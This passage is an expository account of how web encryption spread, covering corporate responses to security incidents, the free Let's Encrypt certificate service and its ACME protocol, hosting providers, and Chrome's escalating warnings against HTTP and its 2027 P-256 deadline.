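Microsoft's response is the clearest case of a firm acting on news about somebody else. On 4 December 2013 its general counsel, Brad Smith, wrote in *Protecting customer data from government snooping* (Smith, 2013) that the company had no direct evidence of unauthorised government access to its customers' data. Microsoft still committed to encrypting customer content moving between its data centres, along with all traffic between customers and its main services, by the end of 2014. Smith said the allegations threatened to undermine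 confidence in online communications. This was a commercial concern because Microsoft sold storage and email to businesses and governments around the world, and could lose sales even if nobody had shown that its own systems were breached.

Much of this was also work in progress. Smith noted that most Office 365 traffic between data centres was already encrypted and that Microsoft was "accelerating plans" elsewhere. In July 2013, Facebook mentioned an industry-wide agreement to finish moving to 2048-bit keys by the end of that year, within days of Yahoo's deadline, so the longer keys were due anyway.

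In March 2014 Gmail stopped letting users read mail over an unencrypted connection, as Lidzborski (2014) announced in *Staying at forefront of email security*. Gmail had supported HTTPS since its launch, but it took six years to make encryption the default and four more to make it compulsory. Each step came within a year of a widely reported incident.

### What happens after ordinary breaches

People remember these four incidents partly because changes followed, so they are a poor guide to how companies usually respond to incidents. Researchers have tried to measure the usual response by studying breach-notification laws, which require companies to tell customers when their data is stolen. The laws generally let companies choose their own protections, so any security improvements they prompt are still largely voluntary.

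*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) explains that data breach disclosure laws rest on the assumption that firms will improve their security because they fear losing revenue. That loss happens only if customers stop buying from firms that suffer a breach.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, measured the effect of such laws on the age of the software that runs firms' websites, which firms rarely report. Web servers often send their software version to visitors, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved this information. The resulting monthly records cover 213,810 American companies with more than 50 workers, from 2000 to 2018. Older software was associated with more hacking. For a busy health-care website in 2017, the predicted chance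 of a publicised hack that year was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. The software's age may not be the cause, since careless firms may have other weaknesses too.

California passed the first breach notification law in September 2002, and no other state had one in force until 2005. Murciano-Goroff used a difference-in-differences method to compare how software age changed at Californian firms and at firms elsewhere. He included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, because a national retailer in Ohio would have had Californian customers and so would have fallen under the law. Californian firms ended up with software 1.8% to 2.8% newer than they would otherwise have had. By one estimate, the gain was about ten days. Among the thousand most visited sites, it was about a month.

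The same records show a much more abrupt change in July 2002, when the developers of Apache, the most common web server program, unexpectedly announced a security flaw. Many firms inside and outside California switched to the corrected version. The shift was so large that Murciano-Goroff started his analysis after it, to keep it from distorting his estimate of the law's effect. Many firms updated at once in response to a specific flaw with a free fix, whereas the general threat of embarrassment shifted their updates by only days.

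Even so, 2002 seems to have been unusual. Murciano-Goroff, Greenstein and Zhuo later examined how long firms took to install updates and found that news of fixes for severe flaws did not "jolt" them into updating. Firms that hosted their sites on cloud platforms updated sooner, and firms with technically complex sites updated later. This suggests that a firm's speed depends more on its routines and whether someone else does the updating than on how alarming the news is.

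Firms may also respond by preparing to absorb a breach. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* used the staggered passage of state laws to show that firms hold more cash once disclosure becomes mandatory. Firms that suffered a breach also held more cash, and they cut both outside finance and investment. The study covers investment as a whole, so security budgets could have grown even as total investment fell, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a breach reliably makes firms spend more.

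The notification laws had a stronger effect where they encouraged a specific security measure. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker's finding that firms encrypted more data in states whose laws excused them from reporting the loss of encrypted data. All fifty states had notification laws by 2018, but economists still disagree about whether the laws reduced the number of breaches.

### Why some incidents changed little

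The state of the remedy explains much of the difference in speed between the four incidents.

| Incident | Remedy when the news broke | First response | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, January 2010 | Gmail's HTTPS option, about 18 months old | HTTPS by default, same day | Compulsory, March 2014 |
| Firesheep, October 2010 | HTTPS on login pages; wider use in testing at Facebook | Options at Hotmail in weeks, Facebook in 3 months, Twitter in 5 | Default at Twitter in 2012 and for all Facebook users in July 2013 |
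| DigiNotar, August 2011 | None suitable for every site | Proposal for public logs, 3 months | Chrome requires logging of all new certificates, 2018 |
| Snowden, from June 2013 | Encryption in use on part of the firms' networks | Public deadlines at Yahoo and Microsoft, about 5 to 6 months | Microsoft's target for completion, end of 2014 |

A firm with a nearly finished remedy can act while an incident is still in the news. If engineers still have to design the remedy, as they did after DigiNotar, attention is likely to fade before it is ready, and someone with a lasting interest must see the work through. Google had that interest because it owned the impersonated site, and it also controlled Chrome. Stark and colleagues doubted that certificate logging would have succeeded with only smaller organisations backing it.

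Having a fix available did not always lead a company to use it fully. *SSL* (2010), by the security company Zscaler, checked several sites on Firesheep's list a month after the tool's release and found that Amazon sent visitors who typed its HTTPS address back to plain HTTP. Amazon already used HTTPS to make customers log in again before placing an order, so someone with a stolen cookie could see a customer's name, interests and shopping cart but could not easily buy anything. The harm was therefore mostly to the customer's privacy, and Amazon had little money at stake. Microsoft, by contrast, stood to lose business customers in 2013, and it acted without any proof that it had been a target.

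Press attention helped only when it identified the responsible party. Butler and Gallagher complained that much of the coverage of Firesheep blamed open Wi-Fi and warned people not to use public networks. Antivirus programs began to target Firesheep itself, and another developer released an add-on to detect it. Facebook advised users to assume that others could see anything they sent over public Wi-Fi. These responses put the burden on users, who could not add HTTPS to a site that lacked it.

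Harm to the firm at fault does not guarantee that its competitors will change, either. In March 2011, before the DigiNotar breach, a break-in at another certificate authority, Comodo, led to false certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found the same intruder's signature on a DigiNotar server. DigiNotar's bankruptcy gave other authorities a strong reason to improve, yet Laurie lists later failures involving the Turkish authority TürkTrust and the French government agency ANSSI. Most authorities began logging the certificates they issued only when Chrome required it.

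The four incidents also did little for the rest of the web. Felt and colleagues credit the publicity about surveillance and tampering with starting joint efforts to promote HTTPS and with moving many large websites to it. But in February 2017, more than six years after Firesheep and more than three after the first Snowden documents, they found that half of the top websites still used plain HTTP by default, and less popular sites were further behind. Reporters were not checking whether the less popular sites' cookies could be stolen, and the owners still had to buy a certificate or find someone to install a free one.

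## Free, automated certificates and the spread of HTTPS

In early 2015, the owner of a small website who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and repeat most of the work every year or so. The non-profit Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and let software install and renew them. This is the clearest example of firms adopting a security practice because it became cheaper and easier, though the effect is hard to isolate because browser makers began penalising plain HTTP in the same years.

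### The price of a certificate and the work of installing it

In *Let's Encrypt*, Aas, Barnes and colleagues compared the mid-2015 prices of the five largest certificate authorities that charged for certificates. A one-year certificate cost an average of $178 for a single domain and $766 for a wildcard, which covers all of a site's subdomains. Symantec raised both averages by charging $399 and $1,999, while GoDaddy sold a single-domain certificate for $69.

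Browsers treated all basic certificates alike, so paying more added little protection. Buyers could not easily see this because sellers bundled certificates with vulnerability scans and warranties. StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial sites since 2011, but it charged a fee to cancel one. That fee became a problem in 2014, when Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, forced many sites to cancel their certificates.

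The work of getting and installing a certificate was often a bigger obstacle than the price. An administrator had to generate a key with obscure commands, send a request to the authority, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate and then configure the server to use it. Usability studies found that installation alone often took more than an hour. According to a 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite, only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

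Administrators also let about 20% of trusted certificates expire before renewing them. Browsers warn visitors away from a site with an expired certificate, so an owner who forgot to renew could lose more visitors than one who had never adopted HTTPS.

The cost of the extra computing had fallen separately. Google reported in 2010 that encrypting Gmail needed little processing power, and Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, attributes the fall to better software, faster processors and chips with built-in encryption functions. Hosting companies, which run websites for other people, faced another technical obstacle. They often put many sites on one internet address, and a server there needs an extension called SNI to choose the right certificate for each visitor. The browser built into Windows XP never supported SNI. Microsoft stopped supporting XP in April 2014, and by late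 2016 XP's share of use was approaching 0.5%.

That left the certificate, the labour and the task of finding secure versions of everything a page loads from other sites. Let's Encrypt could do little about that last task.

### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt issues certificates through ACME, the Automated Certificate Management Environment, a set of rules for messages between the authority and a program on the website's server, called the client. In the most common version, the exchange goes as follows:

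1. The client registers with Let's Encrypt by sending a public key, which identifies it from then on.
2. The client orders a certificate and lists the domain names that it should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token for each name and a choice of ways to prove control.
4. The client puts a file containing the token at a prescribed address on the website and reports that the file is ready.
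5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. Finding the right token there is its evidence that the client controls the site.
6. The client sends a formal signing request, and Let's Encrypt returns the certificate.
7. Before the certificate expires, the client orders a new one. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal.

An owner can also prove control by placing the token in the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names. Let's Encrypt requires this method for wildcard certificates. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, clients passed 266 million checks of domain control, 86% of them with a file and 13% through DNS.

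ACME delivers a certificate but does not configure the server. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) therefore wrote Certbot, a client that also edits the settings of common web servers, tests the result and undoes its changes if a test fails.

Let's Encrypt made its certificates valid for only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal. Despite the short lifetime, 2.2% of the popular sites that used Let's Encrypt were serving an expired certificate in early 2019, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

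An attacker who can reroute traffic between Let's Encrypt and a website can pass the proof-of-control check in the owner's place. Let's Encrypt defends against this by repeating the check from several parts of the internet, and Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reported a plan to go from five checks to seven on 10 November 2026. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén found that one of the methods then used to prove control could let a customer of a shared hosting company obtain a certificate for another customer's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled that method at once, restored it for a few providers that were not vulnerable, and eventually replaced it.

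### Why it had to be both free and automated

Some certificate authorities had offered free certificates and others had automated part of the process, but none had combined the two. Aas and colleagues argue that neither works well alone. If employees check each request, costs rise with the number of certificates, and a free service soon runs out of money. If certificates cost money, someone has to arrange payment before the software can do anything, and a renewal can fail if a credit card has expired. A hosting company with a million customers would have to pay for a million certificates or bill each customer separately.

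According to Let's Encrypt figures quoted in The Next Web's *Let's Encrypt has now issued a billion free HTTPS certificates*, the organisation served about 46 million websites in June 2017 with 11 staff and an annual budget of $2.61 million. By early 2020 it served nearly 192 million with 13 staff and a budget of about $3.35 million. Its yearly cost per website therefore fell from about 5.7 cents to 1.7 cents.

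A free certificate is useless if visitors' browsers do not trust its issuer. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities. A new authority can apply to join the list, but the updated list may take years to reach most devices, especially Android phones. Let's Encrypt's founders first looked into buying an existing authority's trusted key, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million, and made a few unsuccessful offers. In October 2014 they reached an agreement with IdenTrust, an authority that Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already trusted. IdenTrust signed Let's Encrypt's issuing certificate (a "cross-signature"), so any browser that trusted IdenTrust also trusted certificates from Let's Encrypt. By August 2018 all the major browser and operating system makers had accepted Let's Encrypt directly.

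Because of the cross-signature, the first website to install a Let's Encrypt certificate got the full benefit immediately. DANE, a rival scheme for authenticating servers, gave websites no reason to adopt it until browsers supported it, and no major browser did. A website's HTTPS also works whether or not other websites have it, so a subsidy alone was enough for many small sites, unlike in the model of waiting.

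### The organisation and its sponsors

Let's Encrypt grew out of two projects. In 2012 a group at the University of Michigan and the EFF was designing a protocol for issuing certificates automatically, while a team at Mozilla was planning a free certificate authority. The two groups joined forces in May 2013 and founded the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit corporation that still runs the service. In late 2014 Akamai, Cisco, the EFF and Mozilla promised money that paid for equipment and the first staff.

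ISRG spent about $3.0 million in 2018, roughly two-thirds of it on staff. That figure excludes donated services, which reduced its costs considerably. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of its income that year, grants and major gifts 14%, and individual donors 3%. Some of the corporate sponsors ordinarily paid for certificates themselves. Aertsen saw the arrangement, in which several firms jointly pay for something that benefits the whole web, as a way around the problem of costs that fall on outsiders. He also thought a profit-seeking authority would have had little interest in the small sites Let's Encrypt served.

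ISRG (2025) reports that Let's Encrypt grew from 492 million websites to 762 million in a year and now issues ten million certificates on some days. ISRG lists 25 staff, who also work on memory-safe software and privacy tools. In the first ten months of 2025, sponsorships made up 40% of its income, grants 24% and other contributions 23%. ISRG seems to depend less on corporate sponsors than it did in 2018, although the income categories for the two years may not match exactly. It has since announced €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum-resistant cryptography.

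Certificate lifetimes will soon shorten. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) sets a default of 64 days from 10 February 2027, and ISRG plans to reduce it to 45 days in February 2028. Owners can already choose six days. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has limited every public authority to 47 days by 2029. Owners will then have to renew about eight times a year, so customers of paid authorities will also need automation. The forum could hardly have imposed such a limit when most owners installed certificates by hand.

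Automation should also make it easier to replace outdated cryptography. Aertsen suggested in 2016 that automatically updated clients might one day speed up a move away from the signature schemes then in use. Chrome's March 2027 deadline for abandoning one of those schemes is a large test of that idea. Portnoy and Warren reported in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (4 December 2026) that the EFF was preparing Certbot and other software for the change, to protect nearly 50 million domains.

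### How much of the growth came from Let's Encrypt

Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 domains that appeared on a list of the million most popular websites in all five snapshots between 2015 and January 2019. They recorded whether each site used encryption and which authority had issued its certificate. The table shows the sites with no encryption and the customers of Let's Encrypt and of Comodo, a large commercial authority.

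| Snapshot | No encryption | Let's Encrypt | Comodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before launch | 62,142 | 0 | 17,624 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | 23,905 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | 26,411 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | 32,404 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | 32,059 |

The number of unencrypted sites fell by 41,780. Let's Encrypt's 30,229 sites could account for at most about 72% of that fall, and only if all of them were new to HTTPS. The real share is probably much lower, because Aas and colleagues report that 75% of long-ranked sites with a Let's Encrypt certificate had previously used another authority. If the same were true of the 30,229, only about 7,600 would have been new to HTTPS, or 18% of the fall. This estimate is rough because the paper's two counts of long-ranked sites do not match.

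HTTPS was also spreading before Let's Encrypt could have had much effect. Between the first two snapshots, 5,862 unencrypted sites adopted encryption, and by the end of that period Let's Encrypt served only 330 sites. The number of unencrypted sites fell fastest between February 2017 and January 2018, when Let's Encrypt was growing quickly but browsers were also putting more pressure on sites without HTTPS.

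Nine of the paper's twelve authors belonged to the team that started Let's Encrypt, and they conclude that it was responsible for significant growth in HTTPS. Their figures are consistent with that conclusion but come from sites that stayed popular for more than three years, which tend to have more money and better administrators than most. Free certificates probably mattered more to the smaller sites that the sample leaves out.

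Free certificates mainly extended HTTPS to a very large number of sites with few visitors each. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt certificates secured under 4% of new encrypted connections in the test version of Firefox, because the busiest sites bought certificates elsewhere. The rise in the share of page loads that use HTTPS is therefore a poor measure of the effect of free certificates.

### Hosting companies that switched on HTTPS for everyone

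Hosting companies adopted HTTPS on behalf of most owners of small websites. In a master's thesis written independently of Let's Encrypt, Aertsen used public certificate logs to find every certificate Let's Encrypt issued in its first year, and matched the domains to the organisations that hosted them. By September 2016 at least 68% of the domains were at hosting companies, and the true share could be higher because he could not classify another 29%. Three companies accounted for 47% of all the domains: Automattic (which runs WordPress.com), the French host OVH, and the online shop platform Shopify. In January 2016 Automattic alone had accounted for more than 60%.

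More than 90% of the domains at hosting companies were on shared hosting, where many customers' sites sit on one internet address. Profit margins on shared hosting are thin, and Aertsen had considered it the least likely part of the market to adopt encryption. With automation, once a company has set up the client software, each additional customer's certificate costs it almost nothing, even when customers come and go. Hosts could previously reserve HTTPS for expensive packages, but now they could use it as a cheap way to compete for customers.

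Aertsen's data show which domains received certificates, but not whether the sites used them. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, by Mirian, Thompson and colleagues from the University of California, San Diego, and Google, reports an August 2017 scan of a million popular websites. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top 10,000 and 45% of the rest. Newer sites were hardly more likely to have it than older ones. The choice of web server software also made almost no difference, although Certbot could easily configure the two most common programs. Certbot apparently did little for site owners who never looked for it.

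Price and the choice of hosting company mattered more. Among the less popular sites that changed certificate authority, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% of those in the top 10,000. Mirian and colleagues compared hosting companies by opening accounts and building sites as ordinary customers would. Cloudflare, which delivers websites' pages to visitors, switched on free HTTPS for every new site, and 81% of its less popular sites had it. GoDaddy did not offer HTTPS with its cheapest website builder and charged for it with most other packages, and the figure there was 24%. For sites that ran on their owners' equipment, it was 25%.

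GoDaddy also sells certificates, so it stood to lose money by giving them away. In January 2019, Aas and colleagues found about 1.6 million sites running on GoDaddy's own server software, of which nine used Let's Encrypt. Cloudflare's customers rarely used Let's Encrypt either, because Cloudflare supplied free certificates of its own choosing. This suggests that free, automatic HTTPS mattered whatever its source, and that Let's Encrypt contributed by making it available to hosting companies that could not arrange it themselves.

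These comparisons cannot prove that switching HTTPS on automatically caused the difference, because owners who care about security may choose better hosts. OVH and Amazon also don't fit the pattern. OVH switched on HTTPS automatically for its new hosting customers, but only 49% of its less popular sites had it, compared with 60% at Amazon, which left most of its customers to set it up. Both companies also rent out servers on which customers make their own choices, so the averages mix different kinds of users. Mirian and colleagues still calculated that adoption among the less popular sites would reach 69% if the 20 largest hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS.

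Hosting companies remained important as Let's Encrypt grew. By 2019 about 200 had built it into their services. cPanel, a control panel that many hosts give their customers, had requested certificates for about half of the domains Let's Encrypt covered. Aas and colleagues caution that the largest providers that issued certificates to every customer accounted for only 34% of the names. Many other sites were hosted by big cloud companies, whose customers had chosen Let's Encrypt themselves.

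### Certificates for phishing sites

The most common complaint about Let's Encrypt is that it also serves criminals. A fake bank website with a valid certificate used to get the same browser padlock as the real one, and many people had learned to treat the padlock as a sign of safety. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS by 2018, many of them with Let's Encrypt certificates. Critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse such sites or cancel their certificates. The argument was also useful to commercial rivals, several of which advertised paid certificates as safer.

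Aas and colleagues reply that a certificate authority is in a poor position to judge what a website contains. It checks a domain when it issues the certificate, and the owner can change the pages a minute later. It can only deny a certificate to the whole domain, which would be harsh on a news site that had unknowingly carried one malicious advertisement. Mistaken refusals would also deprive legitimate sites of encryption. Let's Encrypt used to check domains against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, before issuing certificates, but stopped for these reasons. The founders argue that browsers and search engines see individual pages and can warn users about a single bad one.

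The reply is convincing about what a certificate authority can know, although the founders also had a stake in the answer, since reviewing sites by hand would have made a free service impossible. It is less convincing for people who trusted the padlock, because free certificates did make that symbol easier for criminals to obtain. As HTTPS became common, Chrome and Firefox addressed this part of the problem by beginning to remove the reassuring signs from encrypted pages and to mark unencrypted pages as not secure.

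## Browser warnings against unencrypted websites

Free certificates made HTTPS cheap, but they gave owners of working HTTP sites no reason to switch quickly. Browser makers, above all Google, gave them one by making plain HTTP steadily less attractive between 2014 and 2026. They started with a small disadvantage in search results and eventually added a full page asking visitors whether they want to continue.

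### From search rankings to a permission prompt

Google first encouraged websites to adopt HTTPS through its search engine. In August 2014, after several months of tests, Google announced in *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) that HTTPS sites would get a slight preference in search results. The preference affected fewer than 1% of searches worldwide and counted for less than the quality of a site's content, but Google said it might strengthen the signal once owners had had time to switch. The EFF called the change "bold and welcome". Owners lost very little by ignoring it, but businesses that depended on search traffic now knew that Google wanted them to use HTTPS.

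Browser makers also began to reserve new features for pages loaded over HTTPS, a policy set out in a web standard called Secure Contexts. One of these features is the service worker, a script that runs in the background and lets a site work offline. Site owners who needed none of the new features lost nothing, so the policy mattered mainly to firms that had ambitious sites and engineers to improve them.

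In September 2016 Emily Schechter, a Chrome product manager, announced that from January 2017 Chrome would mark HTTP pages that collected passwords or credit card numbers as not secure. According to Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust*, she described this as part of a long-term plan to mark every HTTP page. Firefox began warning about pages that collected such data at about the same time. SecurityBrief UK reported that Chrome then extended the label to any HTTP page on which a user typed data, and to all HTTP pages opened in Incognito, its private browsing mode.

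In February 2018, Google's *A secure web is here to stay* gave the date when Chrome would start labeling all HTTP pages "Not secure". Chrome 68 began showing the label in the address bar that July, nearly two years after Google first announced the plan, according to the company's *A milestone for Chrome security*.

DeBlasio and colleagues later described three weaknesses in the label. Many users didn't notice it, it could not appear when an HTTP address immediately forwarded the visitor to an HTTPS page, and it appeared only after the browser had made the insecure connection. The last weakness is serious because an attacker who controls the network needs only one insecure page load to send the visitor malicious content.

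In 2022 Google added an optional setting to Chrome, "Always Use Secure Connections". Chrome tries HTTPS first and, if that fails, asks the user for permission before connecting. In 2026 Google made this the default, first for the more than one billion users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites, and in October for everyone. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome asks once for each site and asks again only if the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. It doesn't ask about addresses on local networks, and users can turn the setting off.

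### Why the strongest warning came last

If a browser warns about most pages, people learn to ignore the warnings, or blame the browser and switch to another one. The first browser makers to add warnings face the most risk, which shrinks as HTTPS spreads. In 2015, HTTPS accounted for 30% to 45% of Chrome's page loads, so a warning before every insecure page would have interrupted someone who opened 100 pages a day 55 to 70 times. With HTTPS at 98%, the same rule would interrupt them twice a day, or less often if the browser remembered their earlier answers.

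Google's explanations fit this reasoning. DeBlasio and colleagues describe the "Not secure" label as the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience while HTTP was still common. Thompson and colleagues say a stronger measure is possible only because of the current level of HTTPS use. Both discuss annoyance but not lost users, so the fear of losing people to a rival browser is an inference.

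The table lists each step with the best available measure of HTTPS use at the time. Because the measures differ, the table shows the order of events better than the exact rate of growth.

| Step | HTTPS use around that time |
|---|---|
| Search ranking signal, August 2014 | Kerschbaumer and colleagues: under 30% of Firefox page loads in 2014 |
| Announcement of warnings, September 2016 | Cloudflare: about 45% in June 2016 |
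| Password and credit card warnings, January 2017 | Felt and colleagues: in Chrome on Windows, 63% of page loads in the United States, 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea, February 2017 |
| Label on every HTTP page, July 2018 | Google: over 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android, over 78% on Mac and Chrome OS, February 2018 |
| Permission prompt for everyone, October 2026 | Thompson and colleagues: 98% of page loads on public sites on Windows, over 99% on Mac and Android, 2025 |

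A browser maker with users worldwide can't base its warnings on American usage alone. In 2017, a warning on every HTTP page would have covered 37% of page loads in the United States and 71% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues argued that more HTTPS in East Asia would let browser makers act more aggressively everywhere. By January 2025, HTTPS accounted for 94% of Firefox page loads in Japan and 91% in South Korea, according to Kerschbaumer and colleagues. The lowest shares were 51% in Sudan and 55% in Myanmar. People there probably see Chrome's prompt much more often than the worldwide averages suggest, although the Firefox figures include local addresses, which Chrome exempts.

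Google tested the prompt on a small share of users before deciding on the default. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page loads and asked them to switch to HTTPS before the launch. Warnings were even rarer in the first figures from the 2026 rollout. Pogorelec reports that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

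Mozilla chose a gentler method for Firefox. Since 2020 Firefox has had an optional mode that asks users before making any insecure connection, but Mozilla reports that fewer than 1% of users turn it on. About two million people had tried it by early 2025, and a third of them had turned it off. In March 2025 Firefox therefore began trying HTTPS first for every page and silently returning to HTTP if that failed. This protects users from eavesdroppers who only listen, but not from an attacker who blocks the secure connection to force the browser back to HTTP.

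Mozilla's telemetry suggests the change raised Firefox's HTTPS requests by at least 1.5%. Firefox has far fewer users than Chrome, so it would have risked more by going first. Google says Chrome is the first browser to interrupt all users by default and hopes other browsers will follow.

### How much the warnings contributed

According to Google, the share of all Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99% around 2020, and has barely risen since. In February 2018, five months before Chrome labelled every HTTP page, the share was 68–78%. Comparing the low ends of these ranges, and then the high ends, suggests that roughly 60% of the rise had happened by then. The estimate is rough because the ranges cover different operating systems and may not be exactly comparable.

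Large websites had moved especially early. Felt and colleagues followed a hundred popular sites that Google did not own. Between February 2016 and February 2017, the share that sent visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. The password warnings were in effect for only the last few weeks of that period. Among roughly a million sites, the share on which HTTPS worked at all rose from 30% to 40% between April 2016 and February 2017.

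Other factors were already encouraging websites to encrypt. The Snowden documents had pushed large firms towards encryption, Let's Encrypt had offered free certificates since December 2015, and the White House had ordered US federal agencies to use HTTPS on their websites. On one Japanese network link, HTTPS grew from about 20% of web traffic in January 2014 to about 40% three years later, so growth there began well before Let's Encrypt or the warnings.

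The timing therefore rules out the 2018 label as the cause of the early growth, but not pressure from browsers more generally. The ranking signal dates from 2014, and Google announced in September 2016 that it would eventually label every HTTP page. Site owners could have switched early to avoid the label, and the adoption figures would not distinguish them from owners who switched for other reasons.

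The growth after the label is just as hard to interpret. HTTPS use rose by more than ten percentage points a year before early 2018 and at a broadly similar pace from then until 2020, with no obvious jump. But adoption usually slows as the remaining sites become harder to convert, so a steady pace may mean the label helped. Free certificates and automatic HTTPS from hosting companies were also still spreading in these years.

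The HTTPS share has hardly moved since about 2020, even though Chrome has continued to label HTTP pages. Thompson and colleagues studied the organisations still using HTTP and found that many had given no attention to switching, although it was not especially hard for them. Many used HTTP only for an address that immediately forwarded visitors to an HTTPS page, so visitors never saw the label or complained. The label seems to have put little pressure on owners who never heard about the problem.

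The permission prompt does appear in these cases, so it is a better test of what warnings can do. The first rollout figures cover only how often users see it. Google's earlier test could not show how site owners respond either, because a site whose visitors mostly saw no warning had no new reason to change. To measure that, Google would have had to warn visitors to some randomly chosen HTTP sites and not others, then compare how many sites in each group switched to HTTPS. Owners would probably have resented Google deliberately treating similar businesses differently.

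### The P-256 deadline

On 3 December 2026 Google turned to sites that already had HTTPS. It announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities with ECDSA P-256 keys. ECDSA uses elliptic curves, and P-256 is one of the most widely used curves.

A browser decides whether to trust a website by following a chain of signatures. A certificate authority (CA) signs the site's certificate with an intermediate certificate's key, and signs the intermediate with the key of a root certificate that comes with the browser. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that Chrome will reject the whole chain if any key above the site's own is a P-256 key, regardless of when the certificates were issued. The site's own key may still use P-256 for now, and the rule exempts private CAs that an organisation has added to Chrome.

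Google and Mozilla moved to drop the P-256 cryptographic standard after an NSA warning, with no known attack on any website. On 2 December the NSA said that AI-driven discoveries threatened encryption, but did not name the algorithms at risk. Several cryptographers suspected P-256, which the NSA had stopped recommending in 2015. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) quotes the cryptography consultant Nadim Kobeissi, who saw no sign that the browser makers believed anyone could break P-256 in practice today. Google presents the change as an interim step before the wider move to quantum-resistant certificates.

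Hurst used the CAs' disclosures and the public certificate logs to count who would have to act. About 23% of unexpired certificates depend on a P-256 key higher in the certificate chain than the site's own key, close to Google's estimate of 25%. Chrome trusts 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys, but they belong to only eight of the 43 organisations whose certificates it accepts. Google's CA, Google Trust Services, accounts for 15.2 of the 23 percentage points, Sectigo for 5.8 and SSL.com for 2.0. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, uses a larger curve and is unaffected.

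These eight organisations have 102 days to meet the deadline. Google had given website owners nearly two years' notice of the "Not secure" label and one year's notice of the permission prompt. The shorter notice is possible partly because few organisations have to change their keys and nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline. For most websites, the CA or hosting company will install the replacement at an ordinary renewal. An owner who manages certificates by hand has to check the chain and replace any certificate early if it would still be in use on 15 March.

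Certificate authorities (CAs) face the harder job, and many usually avoid changing their systems in December. The amount of work depends on whether a CA already has another chain ready. SSL.com does, since 48 of its 52 elliptic-curve intermediates use larger keys. All nine of Google Trust Services' elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256, so it has to move its certificates to other kinds of key before the deadline.

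Google also strongly encouraged website owners to replace their own P-256 keys, but set no deadline. Replacing them would be a much larger change, since a little more than half of the certificates issued the previous month contained such a key, according to figures cited by AsiaOne. Mozilla announced that it was also moving away from P-256, but gave no date. Chrome's date will probably determine the pace for Firefox users too, because a website normally presents the same certificate to every browser.

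### The objection that one company sets the rules

The objection is that Google can change what millions of websites and every public CA must do, although most of them have no contract with it and no vote on its decisions. Some of the people affected are not using a browser. In *Massive change in Public Cert behaviour coming soon*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Constable (2025) wrote that he and his colleagues used public certificates to prove the identity of client machines to servers. Let's Encrypt was ending support for this use, and Constable traced the change to a Chrome policy. "The TLS world is not just Web Browsers," he wrote, referring to the encryption protocol beneath HTTPS.

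Google's power over individual CAs is even greater. Google advised websites with certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock to move to another CA as soon as reasonably possible. Some of the affected certificates named the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, as their issuer. Google also runs its own CA, so it may have a commercial interest in removing rivals.

One reply is that Google gives plenty of notice. Helme, a security researcher, defended the 2018 label by noting that Google had announced it in September 2016 and repeated the plan in February 2018. In *Moving Forward, Together*, which lists possible future rules for CAs, Google says it publishes ideas early to learn what problems they would cause. The ideas have no dates unless Chrome's own policy or a ballot of the CA/Browser Forum sets one, so Google can set a date without a ballot. Early notice is also a weaker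 defence of the P-256 deadline, though a company that fears a serious weakness has good reason not to wait two years.

The P-256 case weakens the suspicion that Google writes rules to favour its own businesses, since its own CA issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates. Hurst, who founded that CA, knew it had chosen P-256 because the signatures are shorter and quicker to check than those of larger curves, which made websites load faster. Experts also expected a quantum computer to break P-256 and larger curves at about the same time, so a larger curve seemed to offer no extra protection against the main threat. Google has now placed most of the burden of reversing that choice on itself.

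The strongest reply is that Google, unlike any government, could end the waiting by putting pressure on millions of owners at once. Google also had a reason to be careful, because a browser that blocks sites people want to visit will lose users. But this protects popular sites better than obscure ones, because a browser can block an old HTTP site with few visitors without many people noticing.

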